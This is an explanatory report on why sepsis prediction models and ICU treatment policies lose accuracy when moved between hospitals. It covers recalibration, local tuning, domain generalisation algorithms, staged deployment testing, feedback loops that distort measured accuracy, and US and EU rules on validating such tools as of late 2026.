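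The variety of training data seems to matter as well as the quantity. Schinkel, Bennis and colleagues (2023), in *Embracing cohort heterogeneity in clinical machine learning development*, found that models trained on several groups of patients could do significantly better in new settings than models trained on the same amount of data from one group. Pike's reversed comparison also suggests this, since models trained on many hospitals kept the benefit of measurement times when moved to Boston.

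Such training sets are still uncommon. Of the 34 studies in Lee and colleagues' review of sepsis models, nine used MIMIC-III and four used MIMIC-IV. Both databases come from one Boston hospital. Combining databases takes a lot of work because each has its own tables, units and codes. MIMIC-III alone has 26 tables, and *ricu*, which describes software for this purpose, notes that even calculating a Sepsis-3 label is not simple. The four databases in the Rockenschaub study all came from Western countries, so its findings may not apply elsewhere.

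### Algorithms built for unseen hospitals

Ordinary training on pooled records minimises the average error over all patients. Some algorithms change this goal in ways meant to help at hospitals that supplied no data. GroupDRO minimises the error at whichever training hospital is doing worst. VREx penalises differences in error between training hospitals. CORAL pushes the model to represent patients from different hospitals in similar ways. With no data from the new hospital, these algorithms all rely on an assumption stated in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), that something true of the training hospitals also holds at the new one.

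*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2021) compared seven such algorithms with ordinary training. In one test, models were trained to predict deaths using data from eICU hospitals in three regions of the United States, then tested on patients from the South. Ordinary training scored 0.879, and the seven algorithms scored between 0.856 and 0.876. A model trained on patients from the South scored only 0.852, so the move to a new region had caused no loss for the algorithms to repair. The researchers found that forcing a model to behave the same way across hospitals could do harm in this situation.

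A model with ordinary training scored 0.718 at detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays from a hospital outside the United States, while a model trained on that hospital's own images scored 0.841. Among algorithms designed to help models carry over, the best, CORAL, scored 0.756 and the worst scored 0.600. No algorithm consistently beat ordinary training.

Zhang and colleagues also tested an artificially severe case by adding an input that gave the right answer for about 90% of training patients and the wrong one for 90% of test patients. The score from ordinary training fell to 0.305, worse than guessing, and the best algorithm reached only 0.400. A model without the misleading input scored 0.879.

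Zhang and colleagues improved results much more by changing how they chose the final model. Researchers normally train several versions and keep the one that does best on patients set aside from the training hospitals. When the team instead used patients from a separate group of hospitals, where the added input was useless but not reversed, ordinary training scored 0.678 and the best algorithm scored 0.733. A developer with records from several hospitals could therefore benefit from reserving an unusual hospital's records for choosing the final model.

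Later comparisons reached similar conclusions. Rockenschaub and colleagues tried five algorithms on their three tasks and four databases, and none consistently beat ordinary training. VREx raised the AUROC for kidney injury in Bern from 0.683 to 0.754 but lowered it in eICU from 0.804 to 0.656. A hospital with no local results could not know whether to expect an improvement or a decline. The researchers suggest that three training databases may be too few for an algorithm to identify which patterns hold everywhere. Nastl and Hardt found that recent causal algorithms did no better than standard models given the same causal inputs.

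When one hospital changes over time, ordinary training on newer records can work as well as a special method. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* applied a sepsis model trained on patients from 2008–2010 to patients from 2017–2019. For every 100 patients, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than in the earlier period. A method that also used 1,500 recent patients without known outcomes did about as well as ordinary training on records up to 2016.

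A newer approach is to pretrain a large model on several databases before adapting it to a task. *Towards Self-Supervised Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series* (2025) trains a model to forecast patients' later measurements from earlier ones, on the hypothesis that it will learn more general patterns this way. Forecasting avoids inconsistent sepsis labels because it requires none. But measurements still depend on what staff chose to test and treat, so a pretrained model can also learn local practice.

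### Recalibration

Recalibration changes a model's scores without changing how it ranks patients. The simplest version corrects for how common sepsis is:

new odds = old odds × (odds of sepsis at the new hospital ÷ odds of sepsis at the training hospital)

Suppose a model is trained at a hospital where 7.1% of patients have sepsis and then used at one where 2.2% do. These are the highest and lowest rates in the four-system study of Epic's model. The odds of sepsis are 0.071 ÷ 0.929 = 0.076 at the first hospital and 0.022 ÷ 0.978 = 0.022 at the second, a ratio of about 0.29. A predicted risk of 30% has odds of 0.43. Multiplying those odds by 0.29 gives 0.126, or a risk of about 11% at the second hospital.

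This is correct only if septic patients look the same at both hospitals, and so do patients without sepsis. Otherwise, the right answer for the same patient can be quite different:

| What differs at the new hospital | Correct risk for a patient scored at 30% |
|---|---|
| Sepsis is rarer, but each group looks the same | 11% |
| Sepsis is rarer, and patients without it show this patient's pattern twice as often | 6% |
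| Sepsis is rarer only because patients are younger, and the model already uses age | 30% |
| Sepsis is equally common, but staff take fewer cultures and record fewer cases | 30% |

The second row could describe a cancer centre, where the effects of chemotherapy can look like sepsis. In the third row, the model has already given younger patients lower scores, so the correction counts their age twice. The fourth row is the most dangerous, because the correction would lower an accurate risk estimate of 30% to 11%, and this change would seem correct when checked against the hospital's own records.

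A small hospital may not know its sepsis rate precisely. If 22 of 1,000 patients had sepsis, the 95% confidence interval for the rate is about 1.3% to 3.1%. The corrected risk could be anywhere from 7% to 15%.

A hospital with enough known outcomes can instead recalibrate the model to its own results, usually by shifting and stretching the scores. Pike tested this after randomly deleting half of the measurements from eICU records. Recalibration restored the advantage of models that used measurement times, but not when the last 12 hours of measurements were missing, because rescaling could not replace the lost information. Models trained on many hospitals often still need recalibration. Rockenschaub and colleagues found that their pooled models frequently overestimated risk at new hospitals.

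### Local tuning

Local tuning can change how a model ranks patients as well as the size of its scores. Tranchellini, Farag and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift*, tested how much local data it needs, using 216,536 stays from Bern, Boston and eICU. They first compared an unmodified borrowed model with models trained only on different shares of the new site's training records. These are the AUROCs for one type of neural network:

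| Move | Borrowed, unmodified | Local only, 5% of records | 10% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eICU to Bern | 0.689 | 0.567 | 0.679 | 0.699 | 0.748 |
| Bern to Boston | 0.665 | 0.523 | 0.686 | 0.751 | 0.750 |
| Bern to eICU | 0.610 | 0.624 | 0.630 | 0.679 | 0.702 |

The same percentage of training records can be a very different number of stays in each dataset. According to the study's preprint, Bern had 29,698 stays, 6.3% of them with sepsis, while eICU had 123,413. So 5% of the Bern training records was at most about 1,500 stays, with fewer than 100 cases of sepsis. For eICU, 5% could be four times as many stays, which may be why a local model already beat the borrowed one there.

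The researchers then compared ways of combining borrowed and local knowledge. Fine-tuning, the usual method of adjusting a borrowed model, consistently did worse than the alternatives. With little local data, fully retraining the borrowed model worked best, followed by training on both hospitals' merged records. With a moderate amount, domain adaptation gave the most stable gains. This method trains on both sets of records while making the model represent the two hospitals' patients in similar ways. With most of the local records available, training on them alone or on the merged set worked as well or better.

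The differences between the better methods can be tiny. In one comparison in the preprint, domain adaptation scored 0.720, retraining 0.719 and merging 0.712. Retraining is more practical because the hospital needs only the borrowed model, whereas merging and domain adaptation also require the original patients' records. The poor results for fine-tuning are consistent with the earlier international study, in which local tuning recovered about half of the lost accuracy, because a method can improve on an unmodified model and still do worse than other updating methods.

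A small hospital may lack the data for any of these methods. A unit with 500 intensive-care stays a year, 5% of them with sepsis, would see only 25 cases in that time. It would need almost four years to collect as many cases as the smallest Bern sample could have contained, and a model trained on that sample alone was barely better than guessing. Staff might change their protocols in the meantime. *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction* concerns a Dutch model that three hospitals had each fitted to their own patients. It notes that local implementation is slow and costly, and that hospitals with little data may struggle to get good results.

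Tuning can also make a model depend on a hospital's current testing habits. The models that Pike retrained on thinned-out records did worse on complete ones. If a hospital tunes a model and later starts testing patients more often, the model could therefore become less accurate until the hospital tunes it again.

### Declining to answer

A model can withhold scores from patients unlike those it was trained on, as COMPOSER, the San Diego sepsis model, does. One general way to set the limit is to measure how unusual each of 1,000 reference patients is and withhold a score from anyone more unusual than 990 of them. About 1% of patients similar to the reference group would then get no score. At a hospital with different patients, the share could be much higher, and staff would need another way to monitor those without scores.

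This check can detect unfamiliar data, but not familiar data that means something different at another hospital. A patient whose lactate test was routine at one hospital may have the same record as a patient at another whose doctor ordered the test out of worry. The model was trained on many such records, so it would give a confident score that could be wrong.

Treatment policies need a check at every decision because each dose changes the patient's condition. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) proposes such a check for programs that imitate an expert. The program follows one of the candidate policies that match the expert's recorded decisions at the training site, and uses a small set of the others as validators. It stops as soon as a validator would act differently.

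For example, Boston records might support two policies that both start norepinephrine when blood pressure is low. If few Boston patients were already on vasopressin, the two policies might lead to different treatments for a patient who is. At a hospital where vasopressin is common, the program would leave the decision to a doctor when the policies differ.

To choose the validators, the method also needs records of how patients' conditions changed under the expert's care at the new site, but not the expert's decisions there. Goel and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the program will rarely stop at the training site and will do nearly as well as the expert at the new site until it stops. The main proof assumes that the same expert policy produced the records at both sites, which is not true of two hospitals with different protocols. The paper extends the result to different experts,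 but the guarantee weakens as their policies diverge.

The amount of data required is another obstacle. Suppose a developer has a million candidate policies and wants 95% confidence that the program stops in no more than 10% of stays at the training site, with a similar limit on its excess cost at the new site. The paper's simplest formula would require about two million recorded stays from each site, while MIMIC-IV has about 73,000. The formula covers the worst case, so a real program might need far fewer. The guarantee also covers only what happens before the program stops, not whether a doctor will be free to take over.

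### Learning treatment policies without pooling records

Hospitals often can't share patient records, but federated learning lets them train a model together without sharing them. Each hospital updates a copy of the model on its own records and sends the changed parameters to a central server, which averages them and sends the result back for another round.

For treatment policies, combining data from several hospitals could fill gaps in what each has tried. In the earlier example, one hospital gave a low dose of norepinephrine to 160 patients and a high dose to two, while another did the reverse. Together, the hospitals have 162 patients on each dose, enough to compare them.

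But the comparison may be misleading. Suppose the doses work equally well, but 85% of patients survive at the hospital that uses the high dose because it has more nurses, and 75% survive at the other. A shared program that doesn't adjust for the hospital would wrongly attribute the ten-point difference to the high dose. If it does adjust, it has to rely on only two patients at each site who received the less common dose, and most of the benefit of combining records disappears. Keeping the records private makes the problem harder to spot because nobody can examine all the patients together.

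The evidence for federated learning that Rockenschaub and colleagues cite comes from medical imaging, where reports suggest it helps models work at new hospitals. Those results are weak evidence for treatment policies, because an image model doesn't have to estimate what would have happened under another treatment.

### One general model or one for each hospital?

A general model trained on data from many hospitals is less likely to depend on one hospital's habits, and small hospitals can use it without years of local records. However, models trained or tuned locally did better in three comparisons. In Boston, the pooled model's AUROC for sepsis was 0.787, compared with 0.824 for a model trained there. In Tranchellini and colleagues' comparison, fully local training beat the unmodified borrowed model at every site. Epic's second sepsis model, which hospitals tune on their own records, also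 outperformed its fixed predecessor, though Epic had also changed the model's design.

Much of this disagreement is about how much data a hospital has. The Boston hospital had tens of thousands of stays, enough to train a strong model. A unit with 25 cases of sepsis a year has too few to do that, and a general model would probably be better for it than a local one.

Hospitals can also combine the approaches. Rockenschaub and colleagues found that training on all four databases, including the one used for testing, generally worked as well as or better than training on a single database. Pike used 10,909 eICU patients to set the weights for blending a model that uses measurement times with one that doesn't. The blend did better than recalibrating the first model alone. As Pike deleted more measurements, the weight on the model with measurement times fell from 0.50 to 0.09. A hospital could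 adjust these weights more easily than retrain a whole network, but many small hospitals would take years to collect data on that many patients.

A local model may achieve a higher AUROC than a general one by predicting what its own clinicians are about to do. In Zhang and colleagues' test with the misleading input, a model trained on the test region's own patients scored 0.963 by relying on that input. A hospital that compares the two kinds of model on its own records could therefore choose the one that is less informative for its staff.

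## How should a hospital test a borrowed model, and what do the rules require?

A hospital can test a borrowed alarm in stages and stop whenever the results are poor. The stages can be much the same as those Zhao recommends for treatment models: old records and simulation, external validation, silent use, limited use and a controlled trial.

| Step | Failure it catches | Failure it misses |
|---|---|---|
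| Map inputs and definitions | An input that the hospital lacks, measures in another unit or records too late | An input that matches on paper but reflects different habits |
| Run the model on past records | Poor ranking or calibration among local patients | Information that reaches the live system later than the records suggest |
| Hold a silent trial | Broken data feeds, late inputs and an unexpected number of alarms | How staff respond to an alarm |
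| Choose a threshold by alarm load | More alarms than staff can answer | Whether answering them helps patients |
| Start on a few wards | Ignored alarms and unclear duties | Rare harms, and problems on other wards |
| Monitor | Later changes in software, patients or practice | Changes that the alarm's own effects hide |

### Carrying out the steps

The hospital has to find out who records each of the model's inputs, in what unit and how soon. In Utrecht, problems found at this stage ended the attempt to install TREWScore. The hospital also has to decide what it will count as sepsis. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that Sepsis-3 labels computed from records don't fully agree with doctors' chart reviews. The labels also leave out septic patients who never got cultures and antibiotics, the patients an alarm could help most. Doctors could read a sample of charts, including some from patients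 nobody treated for infection, to estimate how many cases the labels miss.

Testing the model on past records takes little work because the outcomes are already known. The hospital can discard scores that came after the first culture or antibiotic order, and report results separately for the emergency department, the wards and intensive care. But old records can make a model look better than it would perform in live use. A laboratory result may carry the time of the blood draw even though it reached the record two hours later, and staff may have entered a diagnosis code after the patient went home.

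In a silent trial, the model has only the information that the live system holds at that moment. The alarms can't influence which patients get cultures and count as septic, because staff don't see them. Mass General Brigham and Tufts both tested Epic's second sepsis model this way, but a hospital may not be able to run a silent trial once staff rely on an alarm. Wong and colleagues would ideally have run both versions of Epic's model silently at the same time, but the four health systems depended on the alarms for patient care.

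If a hospital runs a new model silently while an old alarm stays on, the comparison between them will be skewed. The old alarm prompts staff to take cultures from the patients it flags, which can add to the cases it appears to have predicted.

A hospital can also use data from the silent trial to choose a threshold. The best threshold differs greatly between hospitals, as the four health systems' results showed, so a hospital could start from the number of alarms its staff can answer. A nurse who can spend four hours a day on alarms, at 15 minutes each, can answer 16. The hospital can look up which threshold would have produced 16 alarms a day and what share of septic patients it would have caught. If that share is only 35%, managers have to add staff, accept the misses or reject the model. They should also check when the alarms occur, because many may come at once even if the daily average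 is manageable. Wong and colleagues found that alarms at all four health systems were most frequent immediately after admission.

Starting with a few wards lets a hospital see what staff do with the alarm. If those wards switch it on in random order, the ones still waiting can serve as a comparison, as in the Saudi trial of quick SOFA. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) advises hospitals to record which alerts staff override and how long each review takes. It cites a Medicare pilot in which AI screened requests for treatment. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the rest. Without a record of those reviews, nobody could have known how often clinicians overruled the AI.

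Testing a model on a few wards is unlikely to reveal rare harms. If the response to an alarm seriously harms one flagged patient in 1,000, a hospital has a 74% chance of seeing no such case in its first 300 alarms.

### How a working alarm distorts its own results

Passing these tests once isn't enough, because hospitals change and a working alarm changes the records used to judge it. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a model that predicts low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Staff respond to a high score with fluids and hydrocortisone, and the patient's pressure never falls. The record shows a false alarm, although the prediction may have saved the patient.

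Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, restate a demonstration of this problem that they and a colleague published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. Using a published model and its patient records, they simulated staff treating some of the flagged patients who had originally gone untreated. The simulated treatment prevented the bad outcome in some of those patients. The model's AUROC fell sharply as treatment became more common and more effective, even though its predictions had not changed. A hospital that blamed the model for the fall might retrain or abandon a good model.

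Suppose an alarm flags 100 of 1,000 patients. Without extra treatment, 40 of the flagged patients and 20 of the others would go into shock. Staff treat all the flagged patients and prevent half of the 40 cases.

| | Without the extra treatment | As the hospital records it |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who go into shock | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Other patients who go into shock | 20 of 900 | 20 of 900 |
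| Share of alarms that are correct | 40% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 67% | 50% |

Ansari and colleagues propose a correction:

true share of correct alarms = observed share − (alarm's effect on the overall rate of shock ÷ share of patients flagged)

Here the alarm flags 10% of patients and lowers the overall rate of shock from 6% to 4%. That is an effect of −0.02, so the corrected share is 0.20 − (−0.02 ÷ 0.10) = 0.40, which is right. A real hospital can't observe the 6%, so it has to estimate the effect from how well the treatment works and how many more patients now get it. If treatment lowers flagged patients' risk by 20 percentage points and the alarm leads staff to treat an extra 10% of all patients, the overall rate falls by 2 percentage points.

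The correction worked well in the researchers' simulations. When the alarm raised the chance of treatment by 16 percentage points, the uncorrected share of correct alarms was about 65% below its true value, so a true 40% would have looked like 14%. But the method requires a good estimate of the treatment's effect, which is hard to get from records when sicker patients receive more treatment. It also applies only to models that make one prediction per patient or stay, so it doesn't yet work for a sepsis alarm that updates every 15 minutes.

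A sepsis alarm can also raise its own measured accuracy without detecting more infections. Suppose it flags 100 patients, 20 of whom would meet the Sepsis-3 criteria under usual care. Another 30 have worsening organ function for other reasons, such as heart failure. The alarm prompts staff to order cultures and antibiotics for 15 of those 30, and these orders make them meet the criteria too. The share of alarms counted as correct rises from 20% to 35%. If the alarm also prevents some true cases, that decrease can partly offset the added ones, so the steady sepsis rates that Wong and colleagues found are only partly reassuring.

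A prediction can fulfil itself in a more harmful way. If a model predicts that a patient will die, and doctors therefore withhold intensive care, the patient's death counts as a correct prediction. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025), van Amsterdam and colleagues show that a model can harm patients and still rank them accurately by risk after it goes into use. They also argue that a model that is well calibrated both before and after its introduction is useless for decisions, because it has not changed what happens to patients.

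The inputs also change. *Informative presence and observation in routine health data* notes that staff are far more likely to record a model's inputs once the model is in use. If they measure lactate in more patients to get better scores, a lactate test no longer suggests as much worry about the patient as it did in the training records.

Withholding alarms for a random sample of patients would avoid much of this distortion. Ansari and colleagues consider this ethically difficult once staff rely on the alarm. The limited start is a better time for this comparison, because nobody yet knows whether the alarm helps and the hospital may not have enough staff to switch it on everywhere at once.

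Later, a hospital can watch for changes in how often inputs are missing, how scores are distributed and how many alarms go off. It can also track sepsis among patients who never set off an alarm. Ansari and colleagues show that this rate stays valid if the model affects care only through its alarms. The rate would be misleading if staff took the absence of an alarm as a reason not to order a culture.

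### When the model recommends treatment

Zhao's "evidence ladder" for treatment policies has six rungs. The higher ones depend on the lower ones and do not replace them. A hospital that wanted to borrow a vasopressor policy could use the ladder to decide what to ask:

| Rung | Questions for the hospital |
|---|---|
| Formulation | Can staff here carry out every recommended action? Do doctors agree with the reward? |
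| Identification | Have enough local patients received the treatments the policy recommends? |
| Estimation | Do different kinds of off-policy evaluation agree, and how large is the effective sample size? |
| Stress testing | Does the policy still do well with a different reward, sicker patients or fewer nurses? |
| Prospective study | How do doctors use the advice, and do patients do better in a controlled comparison? |
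| Lifecycle | Are doses, overrides or outcomes changing, and who can switch the program off? |

A silent trial reveals less about a treatment policy than about an alarm. Doctors still choose every treatment, as they did in the old records, so nobody learns how patients would have done under the policy. The trial can still show how often the policy disagrees with doctors, whether its inputs arrive on time, and whether it suggests anything plainly dangerous.

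Once doctors can see the program's advice, they may accept, change, delay or ignore it, so Zhao treats the doctors and the program together as the policy under test. The study has to record overrides and response times, because a good program could do harm if doctors followed it only when they were too busy to check it. If a patient must never get a drug, the software should block it. Zhao advises against expressing such an absolute prohibition as a large penalty in the reward, since a program may incur the penalty if doing so brings a gain elsewhere.

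Zhao wants each study to name the highest rung it has reached. OVISS has reached external validation, and the AI Clinician has reached connection to live records. The evidence required should depend on how immediate and reversible an action is, so a vasopressor dose needs more evidence than a reminder message.

The ladder is one researcher's proposal, based on a selective review of the literature. It sets no pass mark for any rung, so two hospitals could follow it faithfully and reach different decisions about the same policy.

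Monitoring is also slower for treatment policies. A hospital usually knows within days whether a flagged patient had sepsis, but a policy rewarded for survival at 90 days takes at least three months to judge. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests watching an earlier outcome as a warning sign, such as five-day survival for a model that predicts 30-day survival. Blood pressure could be a misleading early measure for vasopressors, because the drugs raise it whether or not the patient benefits.

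### Should local tests replace external validation?

Youssef, Pencina and colleagues argued in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* (2023) that success at a few outside hospitals can't establish that a model will work at the next one. They proposed that each hospital test the model before using it and then keep retesting it, much as software companies do with their products. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* similarly argues that hospitals should evaluate models in the clinical settings and populations where they will use them. The Epic results support part of this case, since a fifth hospital could not have determined where to set its threshold from four external tests.

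The main objections to local testing are cost and small samples. To estimate a sensitivity of about 60% to within ten percentage points, a hospital needs roughly 92 septic patients. A hospital with 10,000 encounters a year and a 4% sepsis rate would see that many in 12 weeks, but an intensive care unit with 25 cases a year would need nearly four years. If the unit's model caught 15 of the 25 cases in the first year, its true sensitivity could be from about 40% to nearly 80%.

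Frequent retesting also produces false warnings. If each monthly test has a 5% chance of wrongly signalling a problem, a hospital has a 46% chance of at least one false warning in a year. The Paragon Health Institute, a US policy group, proposes lengthening the interval between retests for devices whose results stay stable. This would reduce the cost, but a hospital that changed its laboratory or testing protocol just after a retest might not notice the effect for a long time.

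Local tests also miss what the hospital itself fails to detect. A hospital that takes few cultures will undercount correct alarms, and a test at a hospital that takes more could expose the mistake. External validation also saves effort. Hundreds of hospitals learned about the weaknesses of Epic's first model from the University of Michigan's study, and most of them lacked the staff and patients to measure those weaknesses as carefully.

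Hospitals therefore need both kinds of evidence. External validation at varied hospitals is a good way to decide whether a model is worth testing locally, and a local test is a better guide to whether to use it and at what threshold. Small hospitals could pool their results with similar ones nearby, but pooling might hide the model's poor performance at a hospital with unusual practices.

### Which hospitals test their models?

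Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025, *Health Affairs*) analysed a 2023 survey of US hospitals. According to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health, about 65% of hospitals used predictive models, and of those, 61% had tested them for accuracy but only 44% for bias. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that local testing was more common among hospitals that developed their own models, had higher profit margins or belonged to a health system. Hospitals that rely on borrowed models are therefore less likely to have tested them.

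Newer figures come from *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), a US health department report. By 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive models linked to their records software. Of those hospitals, 82% had tested at least a few of their models for accuracy, and 71% had tested all or most of them, up from 63% in 2023. Another 15% didn't know whether anyone had tested their models for accuracy. After launch, 58% monitored all or most of their models.

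The report also breaks the results down by type of hospital. These percentages appear to count hospitals that had tested or monitored all or most of their models:

| Type of hospital | Tested for accuracy, 2023 | Tested for accuracy, 2024 | Monitored after launch, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 66% | 76% | 62% |
| Independent | 44% | 41% | 38% |
| Urban | 65% | 75% | 62% |
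| Rural | 57% | 60% | 51% |
| For-profit | 85% | 83% | 81% |
| Government-owned | 55% | 53% | 48% |
| Critical access (very small and remote) | 59% | 59% | 47% |

Independent hospitals made no progress, while hospitals in larger systems improved. But only 37% of independent hospitals use predictive models, compared with 86% of hospitals in systems. As a result, roughly one in five hospitals in each group uses these models but cannot say it has tested most of them.

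The survey probably overstates local testing. Its question covered tests on data from "your hospital or health system", so a small hospital could answer yes if its parent organisation had tested the model only at a large referral centre. The hospital's head of information technology usually answered, and about half of hospitals did not respond. The survey also didn't measure how good the tests were, so one chart review and a three-month silent trial would both count.

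### What the rules require in December 2026

Neither the main US federal rules on these tools nor the EU's AI Act explicitly requires a hospital to test a borrowed model's accuracy on its own patients before using it.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some decision-support software as medical devices. US law exempts certain software for health professionals if they can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), the agency now intends not to enforce device rules for some risk scores, such as one for cardiovascular events.

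Sepsis alarms are harder to classify because they call for quick action. The CITI Program, a training provider, says the FDA's examples of device functions include time-critical alarms such as sepsis alerts. The National Law Review notes that the FDA removed most of the wording that automatically treated software for time-critical decisions as a device, but left it in at least one place. Either way, the rules apply to the software's maker. The FDA can require evidence from that company, but the guidance doesn't require each hospital to run its own test.

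The FDA also lets a company get advance approval for planned changes to a device by submitting a "predetermined change control plan", which describes the changes, how the company will test them, and their likely benefits and risks. A plan could cover retraining a model on each hospital's records, with a test at each site. The local test would then be a condition of the company's approved plan, but hospitals have no general duty to run one. Monitoring plans are rare even for approved products. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* cites a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for surveillance after launch.

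A separate US rule covers predictive tools in certified records software. Since January 2025, developers have had to give users 31 pieces of information about each tool they supply, including its training data, validation and performance. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared these disclosures to a nutrition label. Developers also had to manage the tools' risks. The rule never required hospitals to test the tools locally, but the disclosures gave them something to compare their own results with.

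Both requirements are about to end. The health department's records-software office, ONC, removed them in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), which takes effect on December 28, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*. Nonalgorithmic reports that the office justified the removal by saying that clinicians rarely opened the labels, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule already covered the safety of algorithms. Most public comments on this point opposed the removal, and some commenters argued that the labels' real readers were the hospital teams that buy and oversee such software.

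The nondiscrimination rule requires hospitals that receive federal funds to make reasonable efforts to identify decision-support tools that use inputs such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. A local test for bias would be one way to do this, but the rule doesn't require a test of accuracy.

In the European Union, AI that is part of a medical device generally counts as high-risk under the AI Act if the device needs an outside safety assessment. A hospital that uses such a system is a "deployer" and must follow the supplier's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, monitor how it works, keep its logs and report serious incidents. If the hospital controls the input data, it must also ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. This duty comes closest to requiring a local test, because the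 hospital would have to examine its data to meet it, but it doesn't require the hospital to measure accuracy. These duties don't yet apply to medical devices. The Act originally set August 2027 as their start date, and the European Commission has proposed a delay of up to a year.

In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI published guidance on using AI responsibly. It recommends, but does not require, that hospitals ask how a vendor validated a tool, assess its risks and biases for their own patients, and monitor it after launch.

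Hospitals can still ask for more in their contracts. Nonalgorithmic advises them to require details of a tool's training data, validation and monitoring when they buy it and with every update. A contract could also require a silent trial and let the hospital withdraw if the results are poor. A large health system may be able to insist on such terms, but an independent hospital will often have less bargaining power and fewer patients on whom to test the model.
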